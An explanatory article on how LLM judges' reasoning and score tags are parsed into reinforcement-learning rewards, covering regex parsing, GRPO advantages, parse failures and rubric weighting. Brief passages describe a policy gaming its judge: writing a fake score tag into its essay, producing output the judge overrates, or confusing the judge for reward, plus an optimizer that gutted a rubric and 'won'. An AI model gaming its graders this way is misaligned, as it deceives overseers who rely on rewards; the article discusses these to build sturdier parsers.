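# Reasoning and score tags for turning LLM judges' evaluations into rewards

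## How an LLM judge's written verdict becomes a reward

Reasoning tags and score tags are fixed markers that a large language model (LLM), called the judge, writes around its reasoning and its final score when it grades the output of the model in training, called the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries out responses and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The algorithm needs numerical rewards, but the judge produces text. If the score always appears between the same two markers, a few lines of code can find it and pass it on as a reward.

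### Why some tasks need a judge

Many tasks don't need an LLM judge. If a policy adds up a column of figures, a program can compare its total with the right one and return 1 or 0. If the policy writes code, a program can run the tests. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it depends on a ground truth to check against, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes. An essay on whether a town should close its centre to cars has no such ground truth, because many different answers could be good and they share no string of characters that a program could look for. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, call such tasks non-verifiable, meaning that success does not reduce to exact programmatic checks.

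The line is less tidy than sums and essays suggest. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, studied problems whose answers are equations, matrices or piecewise functions. A right answer exists, but it can take many equivalent forms, and rule-based checkers stumble over them. The team collected 168 answers on which a common checker, math-verify, disagreed with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and compared both with human labels. The labels matched o3 in about 94% of cases and math-verify in about 6%. (The sample contains only disagreements, so it is no guide to how math-verify does on ordinary answers.)

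The choice of grader also affected training. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, averaged 13.3 across the team's benchmarks before training on these problems. Its average rose to 31.8 with a strong LLM as the grader, but only to 16.3 with math-verify. With a small model fine-tuned to check answers, the average fell below its starting point to 9.5, even though that checker had agreed with the human labels on 83% of the same 168 answers.

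Programs also help grade essays. The judge in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses a Python interpreter to check mechanical constraints, such as a word limit, and reasoning to assess criteria about meaning.

### From an essay to a number

Suppose the training system prompts the policy to argue, in at most 300 words, for or against closing the town centre to cars. The policy writes an essay. The system then builds a second prompt, for the judge, from the original prompt, the essay and a rubric. A rubric is a written set of criteria with a scale. In this example, the criteria might be a clear position, relevant reasons and an answer to at least one objection, with a scale from 1 to 10.

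Markers can also be useful in the judge's input. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) put the policy's response between a start line and an end line, and instruct the judge to treat everything between them as material to grade, including any passage in which the policy praises its own work.

The judge's prompt ends with the required format, and the judge might reply:

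```
<reasoning>
The essay takes a clear position and gives 2 relevant reasons.
It raises the problem of deliveries but never answers it.
At about 280 words it keeps to the limit.
</reasoning>
<score>7</score>
```

The reasoning tags enclose the judge's reasoning towards its verdict. The parser, the code that extracts the score, skips this part, though a person may want to read it later if the rewards look odd. The score tags enclose the only part the parser needs. Without them, the parser would have no reliable way to tell which number in the judge's text is the score: 2, 280 or 7. With them, it can take the text between the score tags, convert it to a number and check that the number is on the scale. The same rule works for judging a translation or a piece of medical advice, because the rubric can change while the tags stay the same. Failure to find a valid score is called a parse failure,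 and the designers need a policy for handling it.

Some systems do not require the judge to give a score. In the set-up that *Grad2Reward* (2026) formalises, the judge considers one criterion at a time and answers True or False. The reward is the criterion's weight if the answer is True, and zero otherwise.

Training code often rescales the number before using it. *Vero* (2026), a recipe for training models to reason about images, turns a score *s* on a 1–10 scale into (*s* − 1)/9, so a 7 becomes 0.67. If a task also contains instructions that a program can check, *Vero* averages the judge's rescaled score with the program's result. If the essay keeps to its word limit and the program returns 1, the average is 0.83. That average makes up 80% of the reward. The other 20% depends on whether the policy followed its required format, and overlong responses are penalized. An essay that followed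 the format and avoided the length penalty would receive a reward of 0.87, compared with 0.67 from the judge's score alone.

This reward depends on the judge as well as the rubric. *Judging the Judges* (2026) varied the judge while keeping the rubric fixed, and found that the choice of judge meaningfully affected the trained policy.

### From a number to an update

A 7 on its own gives the training algorithm little to go on, since it might be the best essay the policy can write or the worst. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) gets around this by sampling several responses to the same prompt and measuring each against the rest. The group-relative advantage of response *i* is

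Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the response's reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and the standard deviation of all the rewards in the group.

Suppose three essays receive rewards of 3, 7 and 8. The mean is 6, and the differences from it are −3, 1 and 2. Their squares add up to 14, a third of that is 4.67, and the square root is the standard deviation, 2.16. Dividing the differences by 2.16 gives advantages of −1.39, +0.46 and +0.93. *MedLoc-R1* (2026) defines the standard deviation the same way, dividing by the number of responses, and adds a small constant for numerical stability. Dividing by one less than that number, as statisticians do for samples, would give advantages of −1.13, +0.38 and +0.76, which keeps the ranking the same but makes the updates a little smaller.

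Rescaling all the scores to lie between 0 and 1 makes no difference at this point, because adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive factor, doesn't change the formula's result (ignoring the effect of the formula's small constant). Rescaling matters in a system like *Vero*, which combines the judge's score with other terms before applying the formula.

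The update makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, as *COPO* (2025) describes it. More exactly, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response inherits the response's advantage A. The algorithm takes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that wrote it, and maximises

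min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

averaged over tokens and responses. The clip function holds the ratio within a narrow band around 1. With ε at 0.2, the essay that scored 7 has nothing more to gain from a token once the policy has made that token 1.2 times as likely. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

Because each advantage depends on the whole group, one misread score distorts the update for every essay in it. Ties are also a problem, because if all the responses in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no training signal, as *RePO* (2025) points out. A judge that gives whole numbers on a short scale will presumably produce a fair number of ties. Liu and colleagues, whose judges score from 0 to 9, wanted a more discriminating signal, so they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability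 the judge assigned to each. A judge that assigns a probability of 0.6 to a 7 and 0.4 to an 8 then yields 7.4 instead of a whole number.

### A reward model with nothing to parse

An older design, the scalar reward model, takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, without a written verdict. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer response A to response B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two responses. Training raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's.

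A scalar reward model needs no tags or parser because its output has no format to break. It also writes no reasoning, which Aggarwal and colleagues consider a serious weakness. They argue that this makes scalar models prone to reward hacking, in which the policy finds responses that earn high rewards without being good, and limits the models' usefulness for complex reasoning. They are arguing for their own alternative, a language model as the reward model, but it clearly has one advantage because an LLM judge can follow a new rubric as soon as someone puts it in the prompt, whereas a scalar model learns its standard from training data and generally needs new data to learn a different one.

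*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) combines written evaluations with a scalar reward model. One model writes a rubric, an evaluation of each response and a score for each, all in their own tags. The scalar reward model then processes the entire text, and the system takes its internal state at the end of each opening score tag, just before the written score. The tag marks where to take that state, and the reward does not depend on converting the written digits.

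### Scoring one response or comparing two

The judge in the essay example saw one response at a time, which is pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, it sees two responses to the same prompt and decides which is better, so the parser must extract a label such as 1 or 2 instead of a score. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise comparison is central to collecting preferences, while pointwise scoring matters most when an application requires a calibrated absolute judgment, as in reward modelling and rubric-based grading. The two forms can also be combined, as in the *JudgeLRM* (2025) prompt, which presents two answers side by side and asks the judge to score each from 1 to 10.

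GRPO still needs one number per response, which a comparison does not supply. Liu and colleagues use the win rate. They compare each response with every other response in its group, and its reward is the share of those comparisons it wins. If the judge's choices agree with the scores above, the three essays get rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, which give advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Pointwise scoring gave advantages of −1.39, +0.46 and +0.93. The win rates preserve the order of the essays but not the distances between their scores, so the policy no longer gets a signal that the middle essay was nearly as good as the best one. Whether that is a loss depends on how much one trusts those distances.

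The more immediate objection to pairwise judging is the amount of compute it takes. A group of eight responses needs eight pointwise judgments but contains 28 pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training with a pointwise one on the same hardware, so they decided against larger pairwise experiments.

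### Why the reasoning comes first

A language model chooses each token based on the prompt and the text it has written so far. Here, *x* is everything in the judge's prompt, *z* is its reasoning and *s* is its score. If the reasoning comes first, the judge draws its score from P(*s* | *x*, *z*), the probability of a score given both the prompt and the reasoning. For example, if the judge writes that an essay never answers its own objection, that sentence can lower the score. If the score comes first, the judge draws it from P(*s* | *x*) and then draws the reasoning from P(*z* | *x*, *s*), so the reasoning can defend the score but cannot have helped produce it.

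Reasoning written before a score can influence the score, but it may not improve it. A judge that scores first has still processed the whole essay before it writes a digit; it only lacks written intermediate steps. *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), which uses a judge to evaluate security analyses of mobile networks, has the judge write four sub-scores before a short rationale, to keep the rationale from affecting them. Only experiments can settle which order yields better scores.

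The order of the instructions in a prompt also doesn't guarantee the order of the output. One prompt in *BoRP* (2026) tells the model to formulate a rationale and then assign a score based on it, but requires a single line of output with the score first. The paper labels this prompt "Score-then-Reason". Unless the model has done some reasoning elsewhere, it gives the score before producing the rationale that the score is supposed to be based on.

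### Prompted explanation and thinking mode

Many current models also reason outside their visible answer. Thinking mode is a setting in which a model trained to reason writes a reasoning trace, with its own markers, before its visible answer. The trace appears whether or not the prompt asks for an explanation. A prompted explanation, as in the tagged example above, is reasoning that a judge writes in its visible answer because the prompt asks for it.

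The visible format can therefore mislead about whether a judge reasons before scoring. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) prints the full prompt of a judge that supplied rewards for GRPO training. The prompt requires a structured record with the field "score" first and "reasoning" second, but the judge, gpt-oss-20b, ran in its medium thinking mode and wrote a trace before both fields. Liu and colleagues use a pointwise prompt that forbids any explanation and allows only an integer from 0 to 9, yet their reasoning judges write a trace before that integer. *Vero* uses a judge from the Qwen3 family with thinking disabled, so any reasoning before the score has to be in the visible text.

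Evidence about explanations written in reasoning tags is poor evidence about thinking traces, and vice versa. Nearly any chat model can explain itself when instructed to, perhaps in only two or three sentences, whereas a thinking trace comes from specific training and can be far longer. An experiment that adds "explain first" to a prompt tests the instruction. One that switches thinking on and off tests the trained ability, and we may learn little from it about reasoning tags. If a judge in thinking mode also has to fill in reasoning tags, it reasons twice, and it is hard to tell which of the two passages affected the verdict.

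Anyone building such a system still has to find out how reliably the tags deliver the judge's score to the training algorithm, and whether the reasoning before the score makes it more accurate, measured against judgments from people or a stronger model. A parser may recover every score from a judge whose scores are poor, so reliable extraction doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

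## Extracting scores with one rule across rubrics: the Tinker recipe

Thinking Machines' *Rubric-based Grading for LLMs* is a small working example of turning a judge's tagged score into a reward. It is part of the cookbook, a collection of example code for Tinker, the AI company's service for training language models. Each training example has a conversation for the policy to continue and a list of rubric items, each with three fields. In the recipe's demonstration, one conversation ends with "What is 122 + 12?" Its `rubric_str` holds the criterion, whether the chatbot gets 134. `grader_output_format_instruction` holds the instruction for the judge to put a score between 0 and 1 inside score tags, and `extraction_regex` holds the search pattern for extracting that score, `<score>(.*)</score>`.

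All three fields are data, so changing them doesn't require changing the code. The code lets the policy respond, has the judge grade the response on each item, extracts the scores and adds them up. To grade essays on car-free town centres instead of arithmetic, a developer only has to write new criteria. A judge that habitually puts its score in double square brackets would need a different instruction and extraction pattern, but no new code. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025), which uses the same score tags for a different purpose, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a brief analysis of whether an answer is correct and then puts a score from 0 to 1 between the tags.

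The output instruction and the pattern must match. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which an automatic prompt rewrite changed the requested output from a JSON object (a record with named fields) to a list. The model under evaluation followed the new instruction and its classifications were all correct, but the scoring script still expected an object and crashed. Depending on how the surrounding software handled the crash, either the whole run stopped or the pass rate fell to 0% and the system undid a good change.

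In the addition demonstration, the average reward on test problems rose from 0.354 before training to 0.994 by step 60. Thinking Machines acknowledges that the demonstration is meant for teaching. The criterion contains the right answer, so the judge only has to compare two numbers, and a higher reward almost certainly means better addition.

The cookbook's other script trains on Feedback-Collection, a dataset from the Prometheus project with rubrics for general chat responses. The reward climbs steadily there too, but Thinking Machines warns that this doesn't guarantee a better model and suggests that the judge may also need fine-tuning. A rubric for a chat response contains nothing as definite as "134", so the reward can rise because the responses improve or because the policy learns to produce something the judge overrates.

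### What the pattern matches

The pattern is a regular expression, or regex, a compact description of the text to search for. The two tags match themselves. The dot matches any character except a line break, the star repeats the dot as often as possible, and the parentheses mark the part to return. With Python's default settings, a search gives these results on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Judge's reply | Text returned | As a number |
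|---|---|---|
| `<score>7</score>` | `7` | 7 |
| `<score>6</score> or rather <score>7</score>` | `6</score> or rather <score>7` | conversion fails |
| the tags and the 7 on three separate lines | no match | none |
| `<score>7-8</score>` | `7-8` | conversion fails |
| `<score></score>` | an empty string | conversion fails |
| `<score>70</score>` | `70` | 70, which is off the scale |

The reply with two scores fails because the star is greedy. It matches to the end of the line, then backs up only to the last closing tag, so the match includes both scores and the words between them. If the scores are on separate lines, the dot can't match the line break, so the search returns the first score, 6, which the judge later corrected.

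The code around a pattern can change this behaviour, but the usual fixes have side effects. Writing `(.*?)` makes the star stop at the first closing tag, so the search returns the 6 here too. The DOTALL setting lets the dot match line breaks, so the search finds the 7 on its own line. With a greedy star, DOTALL also lets the match run from the first opening tag in the reply to the last closing tag, across any number of paragraphs.

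The pattern accepts any text between the tags, so "7-8" causes a problem only when the code tries to convert it to a number. A developer who fixes this by taking the first or last number would record a 7 or an 8, a score the judge didn't give.

### A stricter parser

A few more lines of Python deal with all of these cases:

```python
import re

def parse_score(reply, low, high):
    _, end_tag, verdict = reply.rpartition("</reasoning>")
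    found = re.findall(r"<score>(.*?)</score>", verdict, re.DOTALL)
    if not end_tag or len(found) != 1:
        return None
    text = found[0].strip()
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[0-9]+(\.[0-9]+)?", text):
        return None
    score = float(text)
    return score if low <= score <= high else None
```

The function should receive only the judge's reply, because prompts also contain score tags. The Tinker instruction includes a pair of tags around three dots, and the Gemini prompt includes 0.95 and 0.0 in tags as examples. A parser that also searched the prompt could return one of these placeholders or examples instead of the judge's score.

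The function then discards everything up to the last closing reasoning tag, because the judge may try out a score and reject it while reasoning, or quote an essay into which the policy can write `<score>10</score>`. The remaining text must contain exactly one pair of score tags, with only a plain number on the scale between them. Otherwise the function returns `None`, which is safer than returning a number because Python raises an error if code tries to add `None` to a reward.

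If the judge quotes a closing reasoning tag and a score from the essay and then runs out of tokens, the rule still takes the quoted score as the judge's verdict. Rejecting every reply that reached the token limit prevents this.

*SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, instead tries to extract a score from whatever format the judge used. On a scale from 1 to 5, its parser looks in turn for a boxed number, a number in bold, a number in double square brackets, a phrase such as "score: 4" or "4 out of 5", and finally the last standalone whole number on the scale. If the parser finds none of these, the study excludes the verdict and counts it as a parse failure. Judges with fewer than a billion parameters cause most of these failures.

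This tolerance makes sense for comparing many models that write their verdicts differently, and a strict parser would have discarded many clear verdicts. But the last step is a guess. If a judge wrote that an essay "gives 2 relevant reasons" and gave no score, the parser would presumably record a 2. For training, that seems worse than failing to extract a score, because the system can detect a failure and handle it.

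### How often parsing fails

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked seven judges for a single whole number from 1 to 10, without reasoning and in at most 16 tokens. It sorted the replies that contained no valid score into four types: verbal grades ("Score: high"), numbers outside the range, intervals ("7–8" or "around 7") and replies that broke off before the score. The last four columns give each type's share of a judge's failures.

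| Judge | Replies without a valid score | Verbal grade | Out of range | Interval | Cut off before the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.9% | 42% | 26% | 21% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.1% | 35% | 28% | 19% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.4% | 27% | 25% | 16% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.6% | 30% | 22% | 14% | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.8% | 22% | 19% | 12% | 47% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.1% | 28% | 21% | 11% | 40% |
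| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 31% | 24% | 14% | 31% |

The 42% for GPT-4.1 is a share of a small subset of its replies, so verbal grades make up only about 0.4% of all its replies, compared with 0.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column needs some caution because it implies that about 0.85% of all Qwen3-14B's replies broke off before the score, while the paper reports that only 0.4% reached the token limit.

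Even at failure rates of 1 or 2%, a much larger share of GRPO groups contains at least one failure. If failures occur independently and a group contains eight responses, a rate of 0.9% affects about 7% of groups and a rate of 2.6% affects about 19%.

A bare number is also about the easiest format one can ask for. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight judges to find errors in code comments and return error codes and an overall label as JSON. They tested five languages, translating the prompts and even the JSON field names. Most judges rarely returned output that the parser couldn't read, but gpt-oss-20b, which supplied the rewards in *Thinking Without Words*, did so on more than 20% of prompts. Across the judges, the causes were malformed JSON, repetition that ran into the token limit, and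 refusals.

The team also found a failure that is harder to spot. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced readable output almost every time in most settings, but when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, it returned valid JSON with empty fields in more than 60% of cases in Polish and more than 80% in Dutch. A program that checks only whether the JSON is valid would count these as successes. With tags, the equivalent is `<score></score>`, which the Tinker pattern matches. A developer can therefore infer little about another language or prompt from a low failure rate in an English trial run.

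Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, reports the best result by far, with no unusable verdicts when GPT-4o-mini judged the safety of 72,620 model outputs. The judge had to choose one of five labels, which ruled out intervals and off-scale numbers. The parser also removed stray formatting, extracted the first JSON object, corrected variant field names and, if all that failed, searched the text for a permitted label. Some replies may therefore have broken the required format even though the parser always recovered a label.

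Developers can reduce failures by training the judge to follow its format or by using constrained decoding, but the training code still needs a rule for handling the rest.

### What to do with a failure

In the Tinker cookbook, as Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 05* explains, one component gathers several responses to the same problem and another computes their advantages. Whatever the parser returns for a failure goes into that calculation. Suppose the policy writes four essays. The first three get rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, and the judge's verdict on the fourth doesn't parse. Suppose also that the judge, if asked again, would give the fourth essay 0.9. With the GRPO formula, the advantages are:

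| Essay | Reward | Failure counted as 0 | Failure dropped | Judge asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | +0.88 | +1.22 | +0.45 |
| 2 | 0.6 | +0.24 | −1.22 | −1.34 |
| 3 | 0.7 | +0.56 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 4 | none at first | −1.69 | none | +1.34 |

Counting the failure as 0 pulls the mean down to 0.525. The second essay, the weakest of the three scored essays, is now above the mean and gets an advantage of +0.24, so the update makes it more likely. If the system drops the failure, the mean is 0.7 and the same essay gets −1.22. The zero also raises the standard deviation from 0.08 to 0.31, which greatly narrows the gap between the first and second essays' advantages. The fourth essay, the best of the four, receives the largest penalty because the judge wrote "excellent" instead of a number.

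Zero is the right reward if the response itself deserves it, for instance because it is gibberish that the judge could not evaluate. *Vero* can reasonably penalize a policy for breaking the format it was told to use, but here the judge broke the format. Random failures of this kind only add noise, but systematic ones can bias the policy. For example, if long essays more often push the judge over its token limit, giving a zero for each failure trains the policy to write short essays.

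Such zeros can also occur without anyone choosing them. *Custom Scorers*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, warns that the default conversion turns any text it doesn't recognise, such as "pass", into 0.0.

The effect of a default in the middle of the scale depends on the rest of the group. With a default of 0.5, the failed essay in the example has the lowest reward of the four and gets −1.34. If the other three had rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, it would have the highest and get +1.34. A policy that mostly does badly on a task could then get more reward by confusing the judge than by improving its essays.

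*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an early prototype in which a default of this kind hid a complete breakdown. A model assigned to improve the judge's prompt replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then lacked every field the parser expected, so the parser silently entered a 3 for each dimension. The broken prompt "won", and only a human audit caught the failure.

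In GRPO, a breakdown like this would leave every group tied unless the reward had a second component. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a reward that combines a score for a plan's reasoning with whether another model succeeds in carrying out the plan. The paper proves that if the reasoning score comes from a judge that gives every plan in a group the same score, the expected reward ranks the plans only by their chance of success. Training would continue and the reward might well rise, even though the judge contributed nothing to the ranking.

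Dropping the failure avoids inventing a score, but it shrinks the group. With two responses left, the formula gives +1 and −1 however close their rewards are, and with one left there is nothing to compare. The policy also learns nothing from the response that the judge couldn't grade. Excluding failures is riskier in a group of four or eight than it was for Xu and colleagues, who compared averages over thousands of replies and found much the same mix of failure types in the conditions they compared.

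Asking the judge again is the only one of the three options that can recover the missing information. At a failure rate of 2.6%, one more attempt per failure adds only 2.6% to the number of judge calls. If attempts failed independently, 0.07% of verdicts would still be missing afterwards. The real share is probably higher, because a judge may well fail twice on the same essay, and one that always picks its most probable token tends to repeat its reply to the same prompt. Changing the request helps. *RPRA* (2026) uses a separate prompt to have the judge correct an evaluation that the parser couldn't read.

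When a score can't be extracted, the best rule is probably to ask the judge again once or twice, drop the response if that doesn't work, and record every failure. *R^3-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how models reason on a limited budget, separates three kinds of failure that would be useful to record: output that is missing, output that breaks the required structure, and output that is present but that the parser can't convert. For score tags, these would be no tags, two pairs of tags, and "7-8". The benchmark gives zero credit when its judge fails or times out, which is harsh on the model under test, but it stores the failure under a separate status so that it can be distinguished from a wrong answer.

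### A score that parses can still be wrong

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost in parsing and how much afterwards. They told 36 models to end each response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They then extracted the answers with regexes, compared them with reference answers by fixed rules, and checked the results against a strong model's labels, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. The models were answering benchmark questions rather than judging, but parsing their answers is much like parsing a judge's verdict.

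On mathematics problems, Llama-3 70B's measured accuracy was 30.4 percentage points lower with the regex method than with the labels. Parsing accounted for 29.0 of those points, because the model often ignored the format. Gemma-3 27B lost 28.7 points on questions about a given passage, none of them because of parsing. The regex found its answers, but the comparison then marked correct ones wrong, often because they were wordier than the reference. The parse failure rate alone would not have revealed this problem.

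A parser can also misread a valid score without reporting an error. Suppose the pattern for a scale from 1 to 10 is `[1-9]|10`. Python tries the alternatives from left to right, so it matches only the 1 in a 10, unless the pattern also requires the number to end there. The best essay in the group then gets the lowest possible score, and a range check accepts it because 1 is on the scale.

Other errors come from the judge. Xu and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant remarks change a judge's scores. Llama-3.1-8B gave a set of answers an average of 5.84 out of 10. When the team added a note to each answer claiming that most earlier reviewers had disliked it, the average for the same answers fell to 4.28. Human raters who compared 250 such pairs saw practically no difference in quality. The team had already excluded replies that didn't parse, so the lower scores were all valid numbers on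 the scale.

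## Combining scores from many criteria: Rubrics as Rewards

The Tinker recipe adds up the scores for a prompt's rubric items without weighting them by importance. In medical advice, though, a missed warning sign matters more than a clumsy sentence. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each criterion a weight and used the weighted scores to train a policy with GRPO.

The team at Scale AI, an AI data company, used two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, to write a separate rubric for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. A rubric contains seven or eight criteria on average. For example, one might require the answer to name a particular CT scan as the most sensitive test for stones in the ureter. Each criterion is labeled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common mistake).

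### Two ways to combine the criteria

In explicit aggregation, the judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, and code computes the weighted average:

r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge answers yes and 0 if it answers no. Suppose the rubric for the essay on the car-free town centre weights a clear position at 5, answering an objection at 3 and relevant reasons at 2. The essay takes a clear position and gives relevant reasons but never answers its objection. The verdicts are yes, no and yes, so the reward is (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

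Anyone checking this reward can trace the missing 0.3 to the unanswered objection. But essays with different strengths can get the same reward. An essay that only states a clear position gets 0.5, and so does one that gives reasons and answers an objection but takes no position.

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and writes one overall score from 1 to 10, which code rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge can treat a missing position as fatal even if the rubric doesn't weight it that heavily. But a 7 doesn't show which criteria the response failed.

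The prompt for implicit aggregation instructs the judge to consider all the criteria together and begin its reply with a JSON object containing only a "rating", a whole number from 1 to 10. The parser therefore has to extract the rating from JSON such as `{"rating": 7}` instead of tags such as `<score>7</score>`. The prompt includes no instruction to reason before giving the rating.

Gunjal and colleagues don't include a prompt for explicit aggregation, but such a prompt could have the judge answer True or False for each criterion, as in *Grad2Reward*. Each verdict is a single token, so the parser doesn't need to check a score against a scale.

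However, judging each criterion separately produces more verdicts to parse. With 16 responses per prompt, as in the Scale AI experiments, and seven criteria, there are 112 verdicts instead of 16. If 1% of verdicts fail to parse and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a group rises from 15% to 68%. If the code counts an unreadable verdict as a no, the essay loses half the available reward after one parsing failure on the criterion with a weight of 5.

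A yes-or-no verdict also discards the judge's uncertainty, so some systems instead use the probability that the judge assigns to "yes". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) argues that this often changes little, because confident judgments have probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the reward is nearly the same as with plain verdicts.

### Criteria for mistakes

Pitfalls complicate the formula because a yes can mean that the response made a mistake. Gunjal and colleagues describe their pitfalls as phrased positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that a yes earns credit. But their prompt for generating rubrics asks for pitfalls that begin "Does not mention" or "Recommends", with weights of −1 or −2. Code that gives a positive weight to a criterion such as "Recommends the wrong drug" rewards the mistake, even though the parser reads every verdict correctly.

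Negative weights can also push rewards outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the essay rubric has weights of 5 and 3 for good features and −2 for insulting drivers. An essay with both good features and no insults would get 8/6, or 1.33, from the formula above. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for avoiding the insult and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values, so rewards run from 0 to 1. *Grad2Reward* divides by the sum of the positive weights only, which gives this essay 1 and the worst possible essay −0.25.

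In GRPO, all three versions give the same advantages because, within a group, they differ only by an added constant and a positive scaling factor. But the choice matters when a developer averages rewards over prompts with different rubrics.

### Putting scores on one scale

Numerical scores for criteria need similar care. A 7 on a scale from 1 to 10 becomes 0.70 if code divides it by 10, but 0.67 if it maps 1 to 0 and 10 to 1, as *Vero* does. With division by 10, a response with the lowest score still gets 0.1.

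When each response gets a single score, GRPO again cancels the difference. It doesn't when several criteria are summed, because dividing by the maximum leaves some criteria with a narrower range than others. Scores from 1 to 5 divided by 5 can differ by at most 0.8, whereas yes-or-no verdicts can differ by 1. At the same nominal weight, a criterion scored from 1 to 5 can therefore change the sum by 20% less than a yes-or-no criterion.

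Adding the raw scores is much worse. Suppose a judge decides whether an essay takes a position (0 or 1), rates its argument from 1 to 10 and rates its style from 0 to 100:

| | Position | Argument | Style | Raw sum | Average after mapping each scale to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 1 | 8 | 60 | 69 | 0.79 |
| Essay B | 0 | 3 | 70 | 73 | 0.31 |

Essay B has the higher raw sum because it is slightly more stylish, although it takes no position and argues badly. Style outweighs the other criteria only because its scale is the widest. A recipe that allows a different output format for each rubric item, as Tinker's does, needs to convert the scores to a common scale before adding them.

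### Whether the rubrics helped

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the medical models on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, which grades health advice against criteria written by clinicians, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. In the baseline they call direct Likert scoring, the judge scored each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Another baseline also showed the judge a reference answer.

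In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains over direct scoring of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The 2025 version put them at 28% and 13%. Its results, out of 100, were:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Score with a reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Same generic criteria for every prompt, explicit | 24.7 | 34.9 |
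| o3-mini rubrics, explicit | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| o3-mini rubrics, implicit | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o rubrics, explicit | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4o rubrics, implicit | 31.9 | 36.6 |

The science gains are uncertain. The best policy's accuracy of 38.6 had a standard deviation of 4.1 over four test runs, almost as large as the policy's lead over direct scoring. The medical gains are clearer, but HealthBench also uses rubrics, so training on rubrics prepares a policy for that kind of test.

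The reference answers could also explain much of the medical gain, since the rubric writers saw them and the direct judge didn't. A judge that saw the reference answer did almost as well as the best rubrics. But in a further experiment on HealthBench prompts, GPT-4o-mini wrote the rubrics without reference answers, and the resulting policy scored 32.7, compared with 23.9 for direct scoring. GPT-4o-mini was presumably also the judge, as in the main experiments, so the rubrics improved the reward without a stronger model or an expert's answer. Reference answers still helped, raising the score with o3-mini's rubrics from 32.4 to 35.9.

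Implicit aggregation beat explicit aggregation in all four comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a judge balances the criteria for each prompt better than fixed weights do. They may be right, but the weighting wasn't the only difference, because the explicit judge could only answer yes or no, while the implicit judge had ten levels for its overall score. In another test of implicit aggregation, removing the weights from the rubric left the HealthBench score practically unchanged (37.6 without them, 37.2 with them). The judge seems to have made little use of the weights, but this test doesn't show whether explicit aggregation would have done as well with better weights or partial credit.

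### The size of the judge

Gunjal and colleagues also compared judges ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, along with o3-mini. They took expert-approved answers to health questions, had OpenAI's o3 write a worse version of each, and counted how often each judge scored the original higher. Rubrics improved judge accuracy at every size, and the smallest judges gained the most.

They then trained policies with four of the judges:

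| Judge used in training | Implicit aggregation | Direct score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7 | 22.0 |

The paper labels these figures as judge accuracy, but its discussion treats them as the quality of the trained policies. The second reading makes more sense, because a judge that picked the better of two answers a quarter of the time would do far worse than chance.

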